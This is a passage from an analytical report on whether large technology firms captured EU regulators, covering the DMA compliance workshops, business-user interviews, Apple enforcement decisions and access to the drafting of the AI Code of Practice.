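|---|---|
| The harm would be hard to reverse | Met for some of the conduct |
| Economists understand well what causes the harm | Partly met at best |
| Companies cannot easily invent new tactics | Clearly not met |
| The risk of collusion between regulator and company is low | Not met |

They would rather reform competition law by widening its concept of market power, making abuse easier to prove and adding to the list of practices that are always illegal for powerful firms. They do not dispute the need to act, and think most of the DMA's duties target harmful conduct.

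They criticise the DMA's duties as too narrow and detailed, and raise the possibility of a general ban on abusing a dominant position in a digital ecosystem. Such a ban would cover new tactics, but it would also leave officials with more to interpret. Courts could control their interpretations, but slowly. The Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in 2010, decided it in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A company that can afford years of litigation benefits from the delay even if it loses.

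### Wörsdörfer on the two laws

Manuel Wörsdörfer, who teaches management and computing ethics at the University of Maine, has assessed both laws against "ordoliberalism 2.0", his updated version of the doctrine. He wants to keep the founders' hostility to private power while giving more weight to human rights, the environment and public participation.

His 2022 article says that the DMA fills an important gap in EU competition law. Its list of required and forbidden practices gives companies more legal certainty, and the DMA makes gatekeepers show how they comply instead of leaving the authorities to build each case. But he finds its goal of fairness unclear and open to value judgements. Ordoliberals such as Wilhelm Röpke and Alexander Rüstow wanted fair starting conditions, which is different from asking officials to decide whether an outcome is fair.

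He sees a risk of capture when the Commission and gatekeepers work together. Gatekeepers know much more than the Commission does. Close cooperation could narrow that gap, but it could also give gatekeepers influence over how the Commission applies the rules. The remedies he discusses include lawsuits by private parties, confidential complaints from business users, protection for whistleblowers and separating the Commission's regulatory and competition powers. Private lawsuits are especially useful against a cosy settlement, because a rival could go to court even if the Commission was satisfied.

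Wörsdörfer assessed the draft AI Act as it stood in 2023, before the Code existed. He approved of its binding rules, its reach beyond the EU, the new board of national regulators and the public database of high-risk systems. His main complaint was that many providers of high-risk AI would assess their own compliance, using standards from private bodies in which industry has strong influence. Consumer groups often lack the money and expertise to take part in setting those standards.

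Wörsdörfer also worried about notified bodies, the private organisations that check products against EU rules. AI providers pay their fees, which gives these bodies a reason to be lenient. This conflict of interest does not apply to committees that write standards, such as JTC 21, where the concern is who takes part. His article, a review of existing literature, identifies places where capture could happen but does not trace any change in a standard to a company's request.

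He thought public authorities would struggle to correct any of this. The Commission had estimated that enforcement would need between one and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level, which he and other critics considered far too few. He also counted seven kinds of oversight institution and found the relationship between them unclear.

He recommended independent audits of all high-risk systems before they reach the market, more money and technical staff for regulators, and a more independent AI board. He also wanted people harmed by AI systems to be able to complain and seek redress. The final Act allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority, but it still lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

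### Küsters on the workshops and the Code

Küsters applies the worry to the DMA workshops and the consultations on the Code. He writes that the regulated technology companies dominate both, and he warns of regulatory capture.

His evidence for this is thin. For the workshops, he relies on a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory about the technology companies' network of allies. For the Code, he cites another of the group's reports, whose title refers to AI standards. Standards and the Code have different authors and procedures, so evidence that the companies dominate one would not show that they dominate the other. Even if the companies sent most of the participants, that would be unequal access but not yet capture.

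Küsters makes a stronger point when he argues that EU institutions lack the technical expertise to check what companies tell them, which gives established firms an advantage whenever officials work out the details of a rule. He recommends more engineers for the regulators and a right for independent researchers to obtain data under the DMA. Both would help officials test a gatekeeper's claims, whether or not the company was trying to mislead them.

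### The same worry turned against the DMA

Distrust of official discretion can also lead people to conclude that the DMA was a mistake, as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre that applies economics to law, argues at length. ICLE's *Steering in the Fog* argues that the EU has moved from "market oversight", in which officials step in when they can prove harm, to "market ordering", in which they decide what a market should look like.

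Under the EU ban on abuse of dominance, the Commission normally has to define a market, show that a company's conduct harms competition and consider whether any benefits outweigh the harm. The DMA replaces these steps with two goals, fairness and contestability (how easily a rival can challenge an established company). ICLE complains that neither goal has a test for when a market has reached it, so the Commission can always justify another intervention.

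For example, the DMA requires Google to share certain search data with rival search engines on fair terms, but it does not specify how often, in how much detail or with how much protection for users' privacy. Google had proposed quarterly releases covering more than a billion queries. According to ICLE, the Commission chose a very different design, one of several the law allowed, and also made AI chatbots with search functions eligible. That helps the chatbots, but it makes the data less of an advantage for the traditional search engines that already had a right to it.

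ICLE expects capture to come from business users as well. The DMA defines unfairness as an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users that gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage. An app developer who complains about a bad deal is therefore describing a harm the law is meant to correct, and officials have no independent way to tell a public problem from a private grievance. Under competition law, the same developer would have to show that consumers lose too. Consumers are too numerous and scattered to capture an agency, so ICLE thinks a test based on their welfare protects officials from pressure.

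Business users are organised. Epic Games, Spotify and others founded the Coalition for App Fairness in September 2020, three months before the Commission proposed the DMA. That year, Spotify staff promoted the coalition's agenda to the Commission president's office. By 2026 the coalition had more than 80 members and regularly took part in workshops and specification proceedings.

ICLE also draws on a precedent from EU merger review. Two economists found that, before 2004, the officials who reviewed mergers could pursue their own objectives, which competitors and governments could manipulate. The Commission responded by having other officials review draft decisions, appointing a chief economist and requiring more evidence of harm. ICLE argues that the DMA has no equivalent safeguards.

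The conclusion suits gatekeepers, which is a reason to check the evidence but does not refute the argument. Part of the argument is persuasive. Wörsdörfer, who wants a tougher law, also finds fairness too vague. Developers and search engines have their own interests, which may conflict with those of users or of one another. A regulator who hears mainly from complainants could make a product worse for people who were happy with it.

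But the evidence about the Coalition for App Fairness shows only lobbying and access, and much of the evidence against large technology companies has the same weakness. Courts also have more power than ICLE suggests when it emphasises limited review, because the DMA gives the EU's Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Many ordoliberals would also be troubled by ICLE's preferred remedy, a return to competition law in which effects are proved case by case. Such proof requires economists, data and years of argument, which the largest companies can best afford. Ordoliberals have often preferred simple prohibitions for this reason. ICLE objects to both the DMA's rigid prohibitions and its vague goals, but rigid prohibitions leave officials less room to make concessions. The same dislike of discretion could therefore support clearer duties within the DMA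 as easily as ICLE's remedy.

### A state above interests or open to more of them

The founders of ordoliberalism wanted a state that stood above interest groups, but some present-day ordoliberals want it to give more groups a role. Wörsdörfer recommends that consumers, workers and civil society groups help write AI standards, and suggests turning the AI board into a stakeholder forum. Eucken blamed organised interests for weakening the Weimar state and might have seen such a forum as part of the problem.

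The older texts offer some support for participation. Wörsdörfer points out that Eucken regarded trade unions as an essential counterweight to employers. If companies are already in the room, bringing in their opponents may be the closest officials can get to neutrality. The founders' own solution also depended heavily on the character of the people in charge, because a state strong enough to ignore every interest group can also ignore the public. ICLE quotes a passage that Böhm wrote under the Nazi regime, in which he accepted that the state could replace competition with direct commands when it thought them more suitable. The regime later barred him from teaching after he criticised its treatment of Jews, so it is hard to know how much of the passage he believed.

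Wörsdörfer's criticism of lobbying also applies to his own proposal. He objects that interest groups represent only a fraction of society and that voters seldom elect them, which is true of consumer associations as well as industry ones. Küsters tries to avoid this problem by proposing that citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot and advised by experts, decide which values AI models should follow. Companies couldn't build relationships with the members in advance because nobody would know who would be selected, although they could still try to influence the experts.

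An assembly of this kind could help settle what a code should aim for, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a rival's headphones connect to an iPhone as well as Apple's do. Officials need evidence on that from the rival's engineers, whose employer also has an interest in the answer.

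## Who registered for the Digital Markets Act workshops

Küsters's claim that technology companies dominate the DMA workshops relies on a count of registrations. Corporate Europe Observatory published the count in *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network* on 29 October 2024, with the German campaign group LobbyControl and the Dutch research organisation SOMO. In it, Silva, Vranken and Bank examined nearly 4,000 registrations for the six workshops of March 2024 and traced about one in five to an outside organisation with ties to a gatekeeper. They concluded that gatekeepers had used these allies to deflect criticism and distort the debate.

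### Tracing the ties

The raw data came from the Commission. In *Attendees DMA compliance workshops*, Vranken (2024) asked for a list of attendees, their organisations and any affiliation with a gatekeeper. The Commission sent the names of organisations that had "subscribed" to each workshop but withheld individuals' names for privacy reasons. It sent the affiliations only after Vranken asked again.

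Silva and colleagues then looked up the organisations in public sources. For law firms, they used EU court records, a legal directory and the firms' own websites. For lobby firms, they used the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their clients. For trade associations and think tanks, they also checked gatekeepers' disclosures to American investors about whom they fund.

The researchers classed a law firm as linked to a gatekeeper if it was advising one on competition issues or had recently done so. A lobby firm was linked if it was lobbying for a gatekeeper, and an association was linked if a gatekeeper was a member or funder. They counted every registration from a linked organisation, regardless of what the person worked on or which company was presenting.

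Some law firms' registrations can reasonably be linked to a particular client. Skadden had represented ByteDance in a challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper, and ten Skadden lawyers signed up for ByteDance's workshop, presumably on the company's behalf. Freshfields' registrations are harder to attribute. The firm represents Apple and Meta in their court cases against the DMA and had 81 registrations, more than any other organisation. Ten of its employees signed up for both Apple's and Meta's workshops, which accounts for 20 of the 81. Some of the other registrations may have come from employees following the DMA for different clients, including companies in dispute with a gatekeeper.

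The method can also miss ties. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins had set up lobbying meetings on the DMA for Apple, but the firm did not list Apple as a client in the Transparency Register. The researchers did not check academics, because they had no names to look up.

### The results

The researchers linked 848 registrations, or 21% of the total, to gatekeepers. These came from 91 organisations. Law firms were the largest group, with 34, and accounted for 12% of all registrations. There were also 22 lobby firms and 17 trade associations, and the other 18 organisations were economic consultancies (10) and think tanks (8). Gatekeepers' own employees added 5%, bringing the gatekeepers' side to 26%. That was more than business users and competitors (19%) and civil society groups (1%) combined.

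Silva and colleagues also counted how many people at each workshop worked for the company presenting that day, or for a law firm, lobby firm or association tied to it:

| Workshop | Total | Employees | Lawyers | Lobbyists | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 113 | 48 | 24 | 28 | 13 |
| Amazon | 73 | 13 | 27 | 24 | 9 |
| Meta | 67 | 10 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Apple | 55 | 11 | 25 | 9 | 10 |
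| Microsoft | 53 | 15 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| ByteDance | 27 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 0 |

In its press release, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) compared the combined total of 388 with the roughly 80 officials in the Commission's DMA unit. Alphabet's 113 alone would outnumber the unit, which has to supervise every gatekeeper.

However, the 80 officials work on the DMA as their job, while a lawyer who registered for a workshop may have spent only a day on it. A consultant with several gatekeepers as clients could also appear in more than one row. The lobby firm Flint Global, for example, works for five of the six companies. But the table leaves out company engineers and lawyers who work on compliance and never signed up. The companies probably do have far more staff available than the Commission, but a registration list is a poor measure of the gap. Their spending is a better one. In 2023, five of the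 gatekeepers paid outside lobby firms about €8.2 million, almost a quarter of their annual lobbying budgets.

### From registrations to dominance

Taking the total as 4,000, 26% is 1,040 registrations. These could represent anywhere from about 173 people, if each signed up for all six workshops, to 1,040 people, if each signed up for just one. Without names, nobody can work out the true number from the lists.

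The 388 people tied to the company presenting that day make up just under 10% of all registrations. Most of the other 650 or so seem to have had ties to a different gatekeeper. Gatekeepers share some interests, such as a lenient reading of duties that bind them all, but they are also rivals and customers of one another. Meta, for example, distributes its apps through Apple's App Store and could benefit if the Commission were stricter with Apple, so a Meta lobbyist at Apple's workshop might have been one of Apple's critics.

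The gatekeepers' side made up 26% of all registrants, but that total includes many people who probably came to listen, such as public officials (15%), academics (6%), students (3%) and journalists (3%). Compared only with business users, civil society groups and trade associations that had no known tie to a gatekeeper, the gatekeepers' side had a narrow majority of about 53%. Its share falls to about 38% if the comparison also includes lawyers and consultants without known ties, some of whom may have represented business users.

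The mix of attendees looks different again when organisations are counted instead of people. Da Silva (*DMA workshops*, 2023) obtained attendance lists for the four workshops held before the Commission had designated any gatekeepers, and these name each organisation once. The 49 organisations at the first workshop, on self-preferencing in December 2022, included Amazon, Apple and Google. Many of the others were companies that compete with them or depend on them, such as Yelp, Expedia, Spotify and Epic Games. That list had no law firms, but the list for the May 2023 workshop on data had at least ten, including Freshfields and Latham & Watkins.

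Registration figures also don't show who attended or who spoke. One person who asks three friendly questions can affect a discussion more than 20 lawyers who silently take notes. Even the organisers can find it hard to count the online audience. At Apple's 2025 workshop, one Commission official said about 230 people had registered online, and a few minutes later another said close to 500 were online.

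Evidence that the gatekeepers dominated the workshops they attended would have to show who asked the questions, how long they spoke and whether they used up time that critics wanted. Evidence of capture would also have to show that officials judged a company's compliance more leniently as a result. Silva and colleagues provide none of this for the workshops as a whole. They base their claim that the debate was distorted mainly on the conduct of two organisations, ACT and ICLE.

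The count comes from campaigners for stricter enforcement of the DMA, who chose a broad definition of a tie. They acknowledge that organisations do not always agree with their funders. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, received 1.5% of its budget from Apple, but it criticises the company in public and has filed DMA complaints about it. The campaigners published their full list of registrants and affiliations, so anyone who prefers a narrower definition can redo the count.

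### Seats and declared affiliations

The registration form asked people to declare any affiliation with a gatekeeper. Officials told the researchers they used the answers "to ensure there was an appropriate representation" of different kinds of stakeholder at the workshops. The officials were short of time, so they accepted most answers as given and made only limited checks.

The seating rules made some of this less important, since the European Commission had confined consultants and outside lawyers to the online audience. Law firms, lobby firms and economic consultancies account for about 18 of the 21 percentage points in the study's headline figure, so if officials applied the rules consistently, most outsiders with ties to gatekeepers did not attend in person. The checks mattered more for associations, which had priority for seats, because an association funded by a gatekeeper could get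 one.

The study originally reported, wrongly, that almost nobody except gatekeepers' own employees had declared an affiliation. Many registrants had declared their ties, but the list the Commission sent Vranken left out most participants' answers. In December 2024 the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, gave the researchers documents showing that it had declared its own. Silva and colleagues added a correction and removed their criticism of the association.

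They maintain that their conclusions are still accurate. That is true of the 21%, which they worked out from public sources rather than the form, but not of the claim that most of the ties were undisclosed, since nobody can tell from an incomplete list who stayed silent. The corrected article still names law firms and think tanks as having declared nothing, based on the same faulty data. The Commission knew more about its audience than the study first suggested, but other participants did not have that information and could learn of a speaker's ties only by looking them up or hearing the speaker mention them.

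### The App Association

ACT, also known as The App Association, says it represents app developers. In 2023, after repeated questions from LobbyControl, it confirmed that half of its $13.5 million budget came from Apple. According to Silva and colleagues, former employees have said Apple plays a dominant role behind the scenes in deciding ACT's positions. Like Apple, ACT has argued that alternative app stores could damage consumers' trust and cause security problems.

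ACT's Mike Sax spoke at the 2024 workshops of Apple and Amazon, both of which fund the group. Silva and colleagues describe his contributions as friendly and report that he did not mention either company's funding. The errors in the registration data do not affect this criticism, because it concerns what he said at the workshops. Sax later wrote on LinkedIn that Apple was evidently committed to meeting the DMA's requirements and making the new rules benefit everyone.

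The Commission opened an investigation into Apple's restrictions on app developers five days after that post. Officials had presumably been preparing it for some time, so the timing is weak evidence of how persuasive ACT was, but nothing about it suggests that ACT's support protected Apple.

ACT has also taken Apple's side in court. In 2022 it intervened in a Paris case over Apple's contract terms for French app developers. The French economy ministry objected that ACT was "clouded in opacity". The court fined Apple €1 million for abusive terms.

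ACT's members may be sincere. A small developer may well prefer one app store that customers trust to several that they don't. But when an association of app developers praises Apple, it can seem to an official that the people the DMA is meant to help are satisfied. The praise is much weaker evidence of that if Apple pays half of the association's budget.

The other case in the study is ICLE, which Silva and colleagues say has cast doubt on whether the DMA will increase competition. ICLE scholar Lazar Radic attended Amazon's workshop in person, sat next to an Amazon lobbyist and asked whether complying with the DMA was costly for the company. Amazon and Meta report to investors that they fund ICLE, but nobody mentioned this during the exchange. ICLE did not answer the researchers' questions about its funding. It is fair to ask about the cost of compliance, but listeners might have judged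 the question differently had they known that Amazon helped fund Radic's employer.

### Disclosure at the 2025 workshops

The European Commission added transparency measures in 2025 that its annual report does not describe. One visible change is that it now publishes lists of participants. The event pages for the *2025 Alphabet DMA compliance workshop* (European Commission, 2025) and the *2025 Microsoft DMA compliance workshop* (European Commission, 2025) each link to a list, so researchers no longer need to request the lists and hope that officials send complete copies.

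The Commission also asks speakers about their ties. At Apple's workshop, the moderator asked everyone who had a question from the room to give their name, their organisation and any affiliation with Apple or another gatekeeper. The source is an unofficial machine transcript, *Apple/EU DMA Compliance Workshop whisper-generated transcript July 1 2025*, posted by appfairz (2025). Officials may have made the same request in 2024, but if they did, Sax and Radic did not comply.

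A spoken request to disclose affiliations is easy to ignore, and even an honest answer may leave something out. *Giving Voice to SMEs* (2025), by the App Association (ACT), reports that the group attended the 2025 Apple and Google workshops with several member companies, and it names founders or directors from four of them. They warned that how the DMA was being applied could harm trust in apps. The head of a start-up that belongs to ACT could truthfully say that the company has no affiliation with Apple, even though it came with a group that Apple funds. To prevent this, officials would have to ask about indirect ties too, such as who funds the associations a company belongs to.

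ACT describes the workshops as a rare chance for small businesses to be heard, and its members may have had trouble getting in without its help. The Commission also seems to have relaxed its seating limit of one person per organisation, which the invitation to Alphabet's 2025 workshop did not repeat.

It is unclear whether the Commission held any workshops in 2026. Since the 2025 recordings are online, researchers could match them to the participant lists and count how many questions came from people with ties to gatekeepers. This count would be far better evidence of dominance than the 2024 registrations, but nobody appears to have published one.

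## Interviews and enforcement decisions under the Digital Markets Act

Between September 2024 and February 2025, Feasey and colleagues interviewed 21 organisations involved in the DMA process about how it worked. They spoke to three gatekeepers, 14 business users, two civil society groups and two national regulators. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a common set of questions, with room for follow-ups. All participants remained anonymous.

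*Implementing The DMA* (Feasey and Monti, 2025), written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), had already reported on the same interviews, so agreement between the two publications isn't independent confirmation. The CERRE report gives more detail on how many people held each view, while the later article adds four enforcement decisions that the Commission took in March and April 2025.

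Gatekeepers help to fund CERRE. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the 12 organisations that gave this project support or input, as were Epic Games, Qualcomm and four national regulators. The researchers say they worked with full academic independence, and an obvious slant is less likely because the backers include both sides of the dispute. Still, readers may want to remember the funding when weighing the recommendation that the Commission give gatekeepers clearer guidance, which the gatekeepers also requested.

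A more serious limitation of the sample is that nearly all the business users had dealt with the Commission repeatedly, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies that gave up or never tried.

### What third parties cannot see

The three gatekeepers described regular meetings with officials before the March 2024 deadline and called the talks constructive. One estimated that 70% of the content was legal and 30% technical. They mainly complained that officials rarely told them what would count as compliance. Feasey and Monti suggest that officials may hold back because they don't know a product well enough to design a solution, disagree among themselves, or fear that a company will use their advice against them in court. Officials instead tend to reject proposals until the company offers something acceptable, which leaves the company to decide what to offer and when.

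Business users had little trouble reaching officials. Most made the first approach themselves and now had contact every month or every quarter. The Commission passed their concerns to the gatekeeper while trying to protect the users' identities. But users seldom learned what happened next, including how the gatekeeper replied, and some called the process a "black box".

This makes it harder to correct a false or exaggerated claim. Suppose a gatekeeper tells officials that opening a feature to other companies' watches would drain the phone's battery. A watchmaker's engineers might know how to avoid the problem, but they can't respond if they never hear the claim. Six business users thought the Commission lacked expertise, so officials might not spot the flaw in the claim either.

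A lenient interpretation would also leave the fewest traces in private talks, which all three gatekeepers preferred to a formal specification. Feasey and colleagues infer two possible reasons for this preference, neither of which the gatekeepers admitted: the companies may expect a more favourable reading in private, and they may worry that a published decision would oblige the Commission to act if they later fell short of it.

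The interviews therefore indicate that the private talks offered the best opportunity for influence, but they do not show that gatekeepers got what they wanted there. Officials may have rejected most of their requests. Some interviewees thought their input had changed a gatekeeper's conduct, and one regulator said that pressure from third parties had brought improvements. Some Commission staff also follow one duty across several gatekeepers, so they can check one company's excuse against another's practice. One gatekeeper confirmed that officials had compared it with others, although most business users had seen no sign of such comparisons.

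### Public workshops and private ones

Both publications say that about half of the interviewees found the public workshops useful for making gatekeepers explain themselves. In the CERRE report's annex, however, five interviewees found them useful and ten, including two gatekeepers, did not. Critics said the meetings were too large, gatekeepers left questions unanswered and nobody followed up. One business user said some answers were misleading or even wrong. No interviewee thought the workshops had significantly changed a gatekeeper's behaviour.

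Many interviewees blamed the Commission for being too passive. At least part of this passivity was deliberate. *Apple EU DMA compliance workshop whisper transcript*, an unofficial machine transcript posted by steventroughtonsmith, records an official saying that the Commission will stick to "moderating and listening" and will not give its views that day.

If the workshops changed so little, gatekeepers would gain little by filling the seats, so their share of registrations matters less than campaigners suggest. However, the interviews took place before the 2025 workshops, which may have worked better.

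The Commission also held private workshops, each on a particular duty. Five business users and one regulator said these allowed more real discussion than the public events. The regulator thought one of these workshops was the most valuable meeting of all because it went into technical detail and reduced the gatekeeper's information advantage. One business user had the impression that officials were looking for a compromise between the two sides.

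These meetings give some insight into an otherwise opaque process, but only to those invited. One business user said the Commission had left it out of some meetings, and another did not seem to know the meetings existed. The regulator did not know how officials chose the participants, but noticed that those invited included larger companies and firms that had already publicly shown an interest.

### Trade associations and the fear of retaliation

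The Commission encourages business users to speak through trade associations. This helps officials reach smaller firms that would not come to Brussels on their own and see where companies agree. Larger firms still get individual meetings. Associations look for a common position, which may be hard to find. Feasey and Monti suspect that business users agree more readily that a gatekeeper is breaking the rules than on what it should do instead. Some interviewees feared that joint meetings would expose these differences and that gatekeepers would exploit them to delay compliance.

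One business user said a gatekeeper had contacted it and tried to persuade it to support the gatekeeper's position at the Commission. That may be ordinary lobbying, but it is difficult for a business to refuse a company that controls access to its customers.

Three business users spoke of a "fear factor". One of them said it had faced retaliation and that a gatekeeper could also punish it in markets outside the EU, where the DMA does not apply. An association can shield its members, although a gatekeeper may be able to identify them. Another business user thought non-disclosure agreements might keep companies from giving the Commission evidence unless officials formally demanded it.

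Feasey and Monti take no position on whether the fear is justified. Either way, it can distort the process, because the Commission hears less from the companies that depend most on a gatekeeper. The interviews may also understate the problem, since a company too frightened to talk to officials is unlikely to talk to researchers.

### Apple's duties before and after consultation

Enforcement decisions are better evidence of results. In September 2024, after more than ten meetings and a series of monthly reports, the Commission opened its two specification cases about Apple. One concerned how iPhones work with other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones. The other concerned the process developers use to request access to iPhone and iPad features.

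In the case about devices, readers can compare the measures proposed in the European Commission's *For Public Consultation in Case DMA.100203* (2024) with the final ones in its *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025).

| Feature | Proposal, December 2024 | Decision, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone notifications on other brands' watches | Same access as the Apple Watch by the end of 2025 | Same access, as a test version by the end of 2025 and in full by 1 June 2026 |
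| Sending files to nearby devices | Open Apple's AirDrop to other devices, and let rivals build similar services | Let rivals build similar services |
| Playing media on another device | Open Apple's AirPlay to other devices, and let rivals build similar services | Let rivals build similar services |
| Future improvements to these features | Available to others as soon as Apple's own devices have them | Same |

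The decision keeps most of the proposal and covers nine features, including automatic switching of headphones between devices and the pairing that starts when someone brings new earphones close to an iPhone. Apple must give other companies access to these features free of charge, and the features must work as well with those companies' products as with Apple's own.

The summary no longer lists separate duties for AirDrop and AirPlay. Under the proposal, another company's laptop would have appeared among the AirDrop destinations on an iPhone, and the laptop's owner could have received a photo with no extra software on the phone. Under the final version, a rival gets the access it needs to build its own service but must persuade people to use it. That access is still valuable to a company that wants to compete with AirDrop, but less so to one that only wants its laptop to work with people's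 existing iPhones.

The Commission also gave Apple five more months for notifications, although, according to Feasey and colleagues, it wrote in the decision that Apple should have started this work earlier.

Apple was not the only party that may have influenced the two changes. The Commission received 63 contributions from third parties and shared them all with Apple, which sent its own reply on 20 January 2025. Some third parties opposed the measures. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures* (2025), from an American technology policy think tank, argued that they would impose "substantial and unnecessary costs". The Commission must also keep its measures proportionate, and it may have decided that opening both AirDrop and its underlying technology went too far. The summary does not explain the change or show whether Apple asked for it.

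In the second case, the Commission again made a concession but attached conditions. It would have preferred Apple to make features open by design, so that developers did not have to ask for them, but it accepted Apple's system of individual requests. It required the system to be "fast, transparent and predictable" and expected audits and performance figures. Not all supporters of stronger duties were satisfied. In Competition Wave's *Biting into better interoperability* (2025), a contributor to a joint civil society submission wrote that the Commission had paid it "rather selective attention".

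In September 2025, the Commission refused Apple's request for waivers from five technical obligations, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

A later case went further in the gatekeeper's favour. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* compares the draft and final measures for opening Google's Android system to rival AI assistants. The Commission kept 12 of the 13 proposed features but placed five of them under a certification scheme that Google will run. The article describes this as a return of the discretion the Commission had denied Apple. The scheme may be reasonable if officials accepted Google's security arguments, but it gives Google some say over which competitors get access.

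### The fines and the appeals

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million over its App Store rules and Meta €200 million over users' consent to the combining of their data. Both fines were far below the legal maximum, but they and the specification decisions are still hard to reconcile with a regulator that serves the gatekeepers' interests. The Commission could instead have continued talking in private, and few outsiders would have known what it had conceded.

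Both companies challenged their fines in the EU's General Court, which does not appear to have ruled on either by December 2026. Digital Watch's *Apple sues European Commission over DMA interoperability ruling* reports that Apple has also challenged the decision on connected devices, arguing that it would benefit "data-hungry" companies such as Meta and Samsung. An interoperability case was still open in May 2026, when the free-software charity FSFE (2026) announced that it had permission to intervene in support of interoperability.

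Apple lost a different case on 8 July 2026, when the General Court upheld the company's designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and the iPhone's operating system, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026). Apple could still appeal on points of law, the South China Morning Post reported in *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026). The Commission had designated Apple in September 2023, almost three years before the judgment. An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, which limits what a company can gain from a slow case.

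### What delay is worth

Apple's interoperability duty took effect in March 2024, but the deadline for giving other watches full access to notifications was June 2026, almost 27 months later. The specification decision did not assess whether Apple had broken the law in the meantime and could not include a fine. It clarified watchmakers' rights from then on, but gave no remedy to any watchmaker that had lost sales during the wait.

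Gatekeepers can also avoid a penalty by changing their practices after an investigation starts. The Commission investigated how easily iPhone users could change default settings and remove apps. Apple made changes after what the Commission called "intense regulatory dialogue", and the Commission closed the case. It published the closing decision in June 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes full Apple DMA decisions on interoperability, software* (2025). Users probably got a better product sooner than they would have through litigation. But if companies expect this treatment, they have little reason to comply before an investigation begins. One business user said that gatekeepers changed their measures only after the Commission had started proceedings.

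Other cases take a long time. The European Commission's *Commission decision opening a proceeding pursuant to Article 20(1)* (2024) began an inquiry into Apple's new terms for app developers on 24 June 2024. The DMA sets a target of 12 months for such cases. Sixteen months after the inquiry began, Article 19's *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) was still urging the Commission to find that Apple had broken the law.

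Delay helps a gatekeeper no matter who causes it, so delay alone is weak evidence of capture. Most interviewees thought the Commission had too few staff, and some changes to an operating system do take many months. Feasey and colleagues accept that some gradual compliance is unavoidable, but warn that it can weaken the result. For example, people who are shown successive versions of a browser choice screen may stop paying attention. Some business users suspected gatekeepers of deliberately holding out until AI made the regulated products obsolete.

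The Apple device case offers evidence both for and against regulatory capture. More than ten private meetings did not secure equal access for rivals, which suggests that a gatekeeper can use dialogue to delay compliance. The Commission then lost patience and imposed detailed measures within six months, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do. The evidence better fits a regulator that gives gatekeepers time and some flexibility than one that lets them decide what the law requires.

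### The gatekeepers' complaint about rivals

Apple thinks the Commission is biased in the opposite direction. In its response to the review of the DMA, Apple (2025) complained that officials had changed their interpretation of the law to suit "powerful, vested interests", mainly a few large developers, and had worked "hand-in-hand" with third parties against the company. By Apple's count, the Commission had targeted it five times, more than all other companies combined. Apple wants an independent agency to take over enforcement, though it would prefer that the DMA be repealed.

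Some interviewees partly supported this. One gatekeeper and one business user thought the Commission chose its cases by the number of complaints, and another business user thought it paid more attention to prominent companies. Apple also quotes a report that the Computer and Communications Industry Association commissioned from the law firm King & Spalding. The report warns that officials may hear only from the most active business users, and it calls the consultation of third parties a "black box", a phrase business users also used for the Commission's talks with gatekeepers.

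But Apple also says it held more than 200 meetings with the Commission. If these took place over the two years after its designation, Apple met officials nearly twice a week, while most of the business users interviewed had contact monthly or quarterly. The difference does not prove favouritism, since Apple has more duties to discuss than any single developer, but it makes it hard to argue that officials would not listen to Apple.

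The DMA exists partly to help business users, so a decision in their favour may simply apply the law correctly. Apple's better argument is that some decisions harm the public. It objects that other companies can now obtain the full content of users' notifications and a history of their Wi-Fi passwords, which Apple says even it cannot see. For Wi-Fi, the Commission responded by requiring the same user controls and permissions that Apple applies to its own devices. Security engineers would need to assess whether those are sufficient when the recipient has a different business model from Apple's, because a count of meetings cannot show this.

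## Who had access to the drafting of the AI Code of Practice

The drafting of the Code is easier to reconstruct than Apple's 200 meetings with the Commission, because the AI Office announced most stages in advance. Nobody disputes that model providers met the chairs in sessions closed to other participants, but people disagree about whether that was fair, how much the others could say in the meetings they did attend, and who saw the text in the last weeks before publication.

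### What participants could do at each stage

The July 2024 consultation drew more than 430 responses. Eligible organisations that answered a separate call for participants joined the plenary, which the chairs consulted on each draft. The timetable below is based on the European Commission's March 2025 web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the notices that came with the drafts.

| Stage | All participants | Model providers only |
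|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Consultation; opening plenary on 30 September 2024 | Workshop on 23 October |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Working groups, plenary, written comments | Workshop |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Working groups, plenary, written comments until 15 January | Workshops in the week of 20 January |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Working groups, plenary, written comments until 30 March | Workshops in the week of 24 March |
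| Final text, 10 July 2025 | No further round of comments | Private talks with leading companies in June |

Participants had the most equal access to the drafting through written comments. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft, all through the same online platform, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The AI Office had promised two weeks for comments, but participants got 27 days for the second draft, including Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third.

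Written comments on the second draft were due on 15 January, but the working group on risk management inside companies was not scheduled to meet until the 16th, and the one on copyright until the 17th. A writers' association that wanted to hear the chairs explain the copyright measures before commenting in writing would have missed the deadline. Model providers could still raise points with the chairs the following week, in workshops held for providers.

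Providers were also the only group of stakeholders to have their own meeting with the chairs before a text existed. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* explains that the chairs based the first draft on the consultation and the October workshop. This early access could matter a lot, since a first draft settles what everyone argues about afterwards. But the companies did not like the resulting draft, and they objected strongly to the copyright measures in the first two versions.

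Governments and lawmakers had separate access too. The chairs presented the first draft to national experts on 27 November, reported to the AI Board on 10 December and met a European Parliament working group the next day. Civil society groups and the businesses that build products on AI models had no meetings of their own until after the third draft.

### The April 2025 investigation

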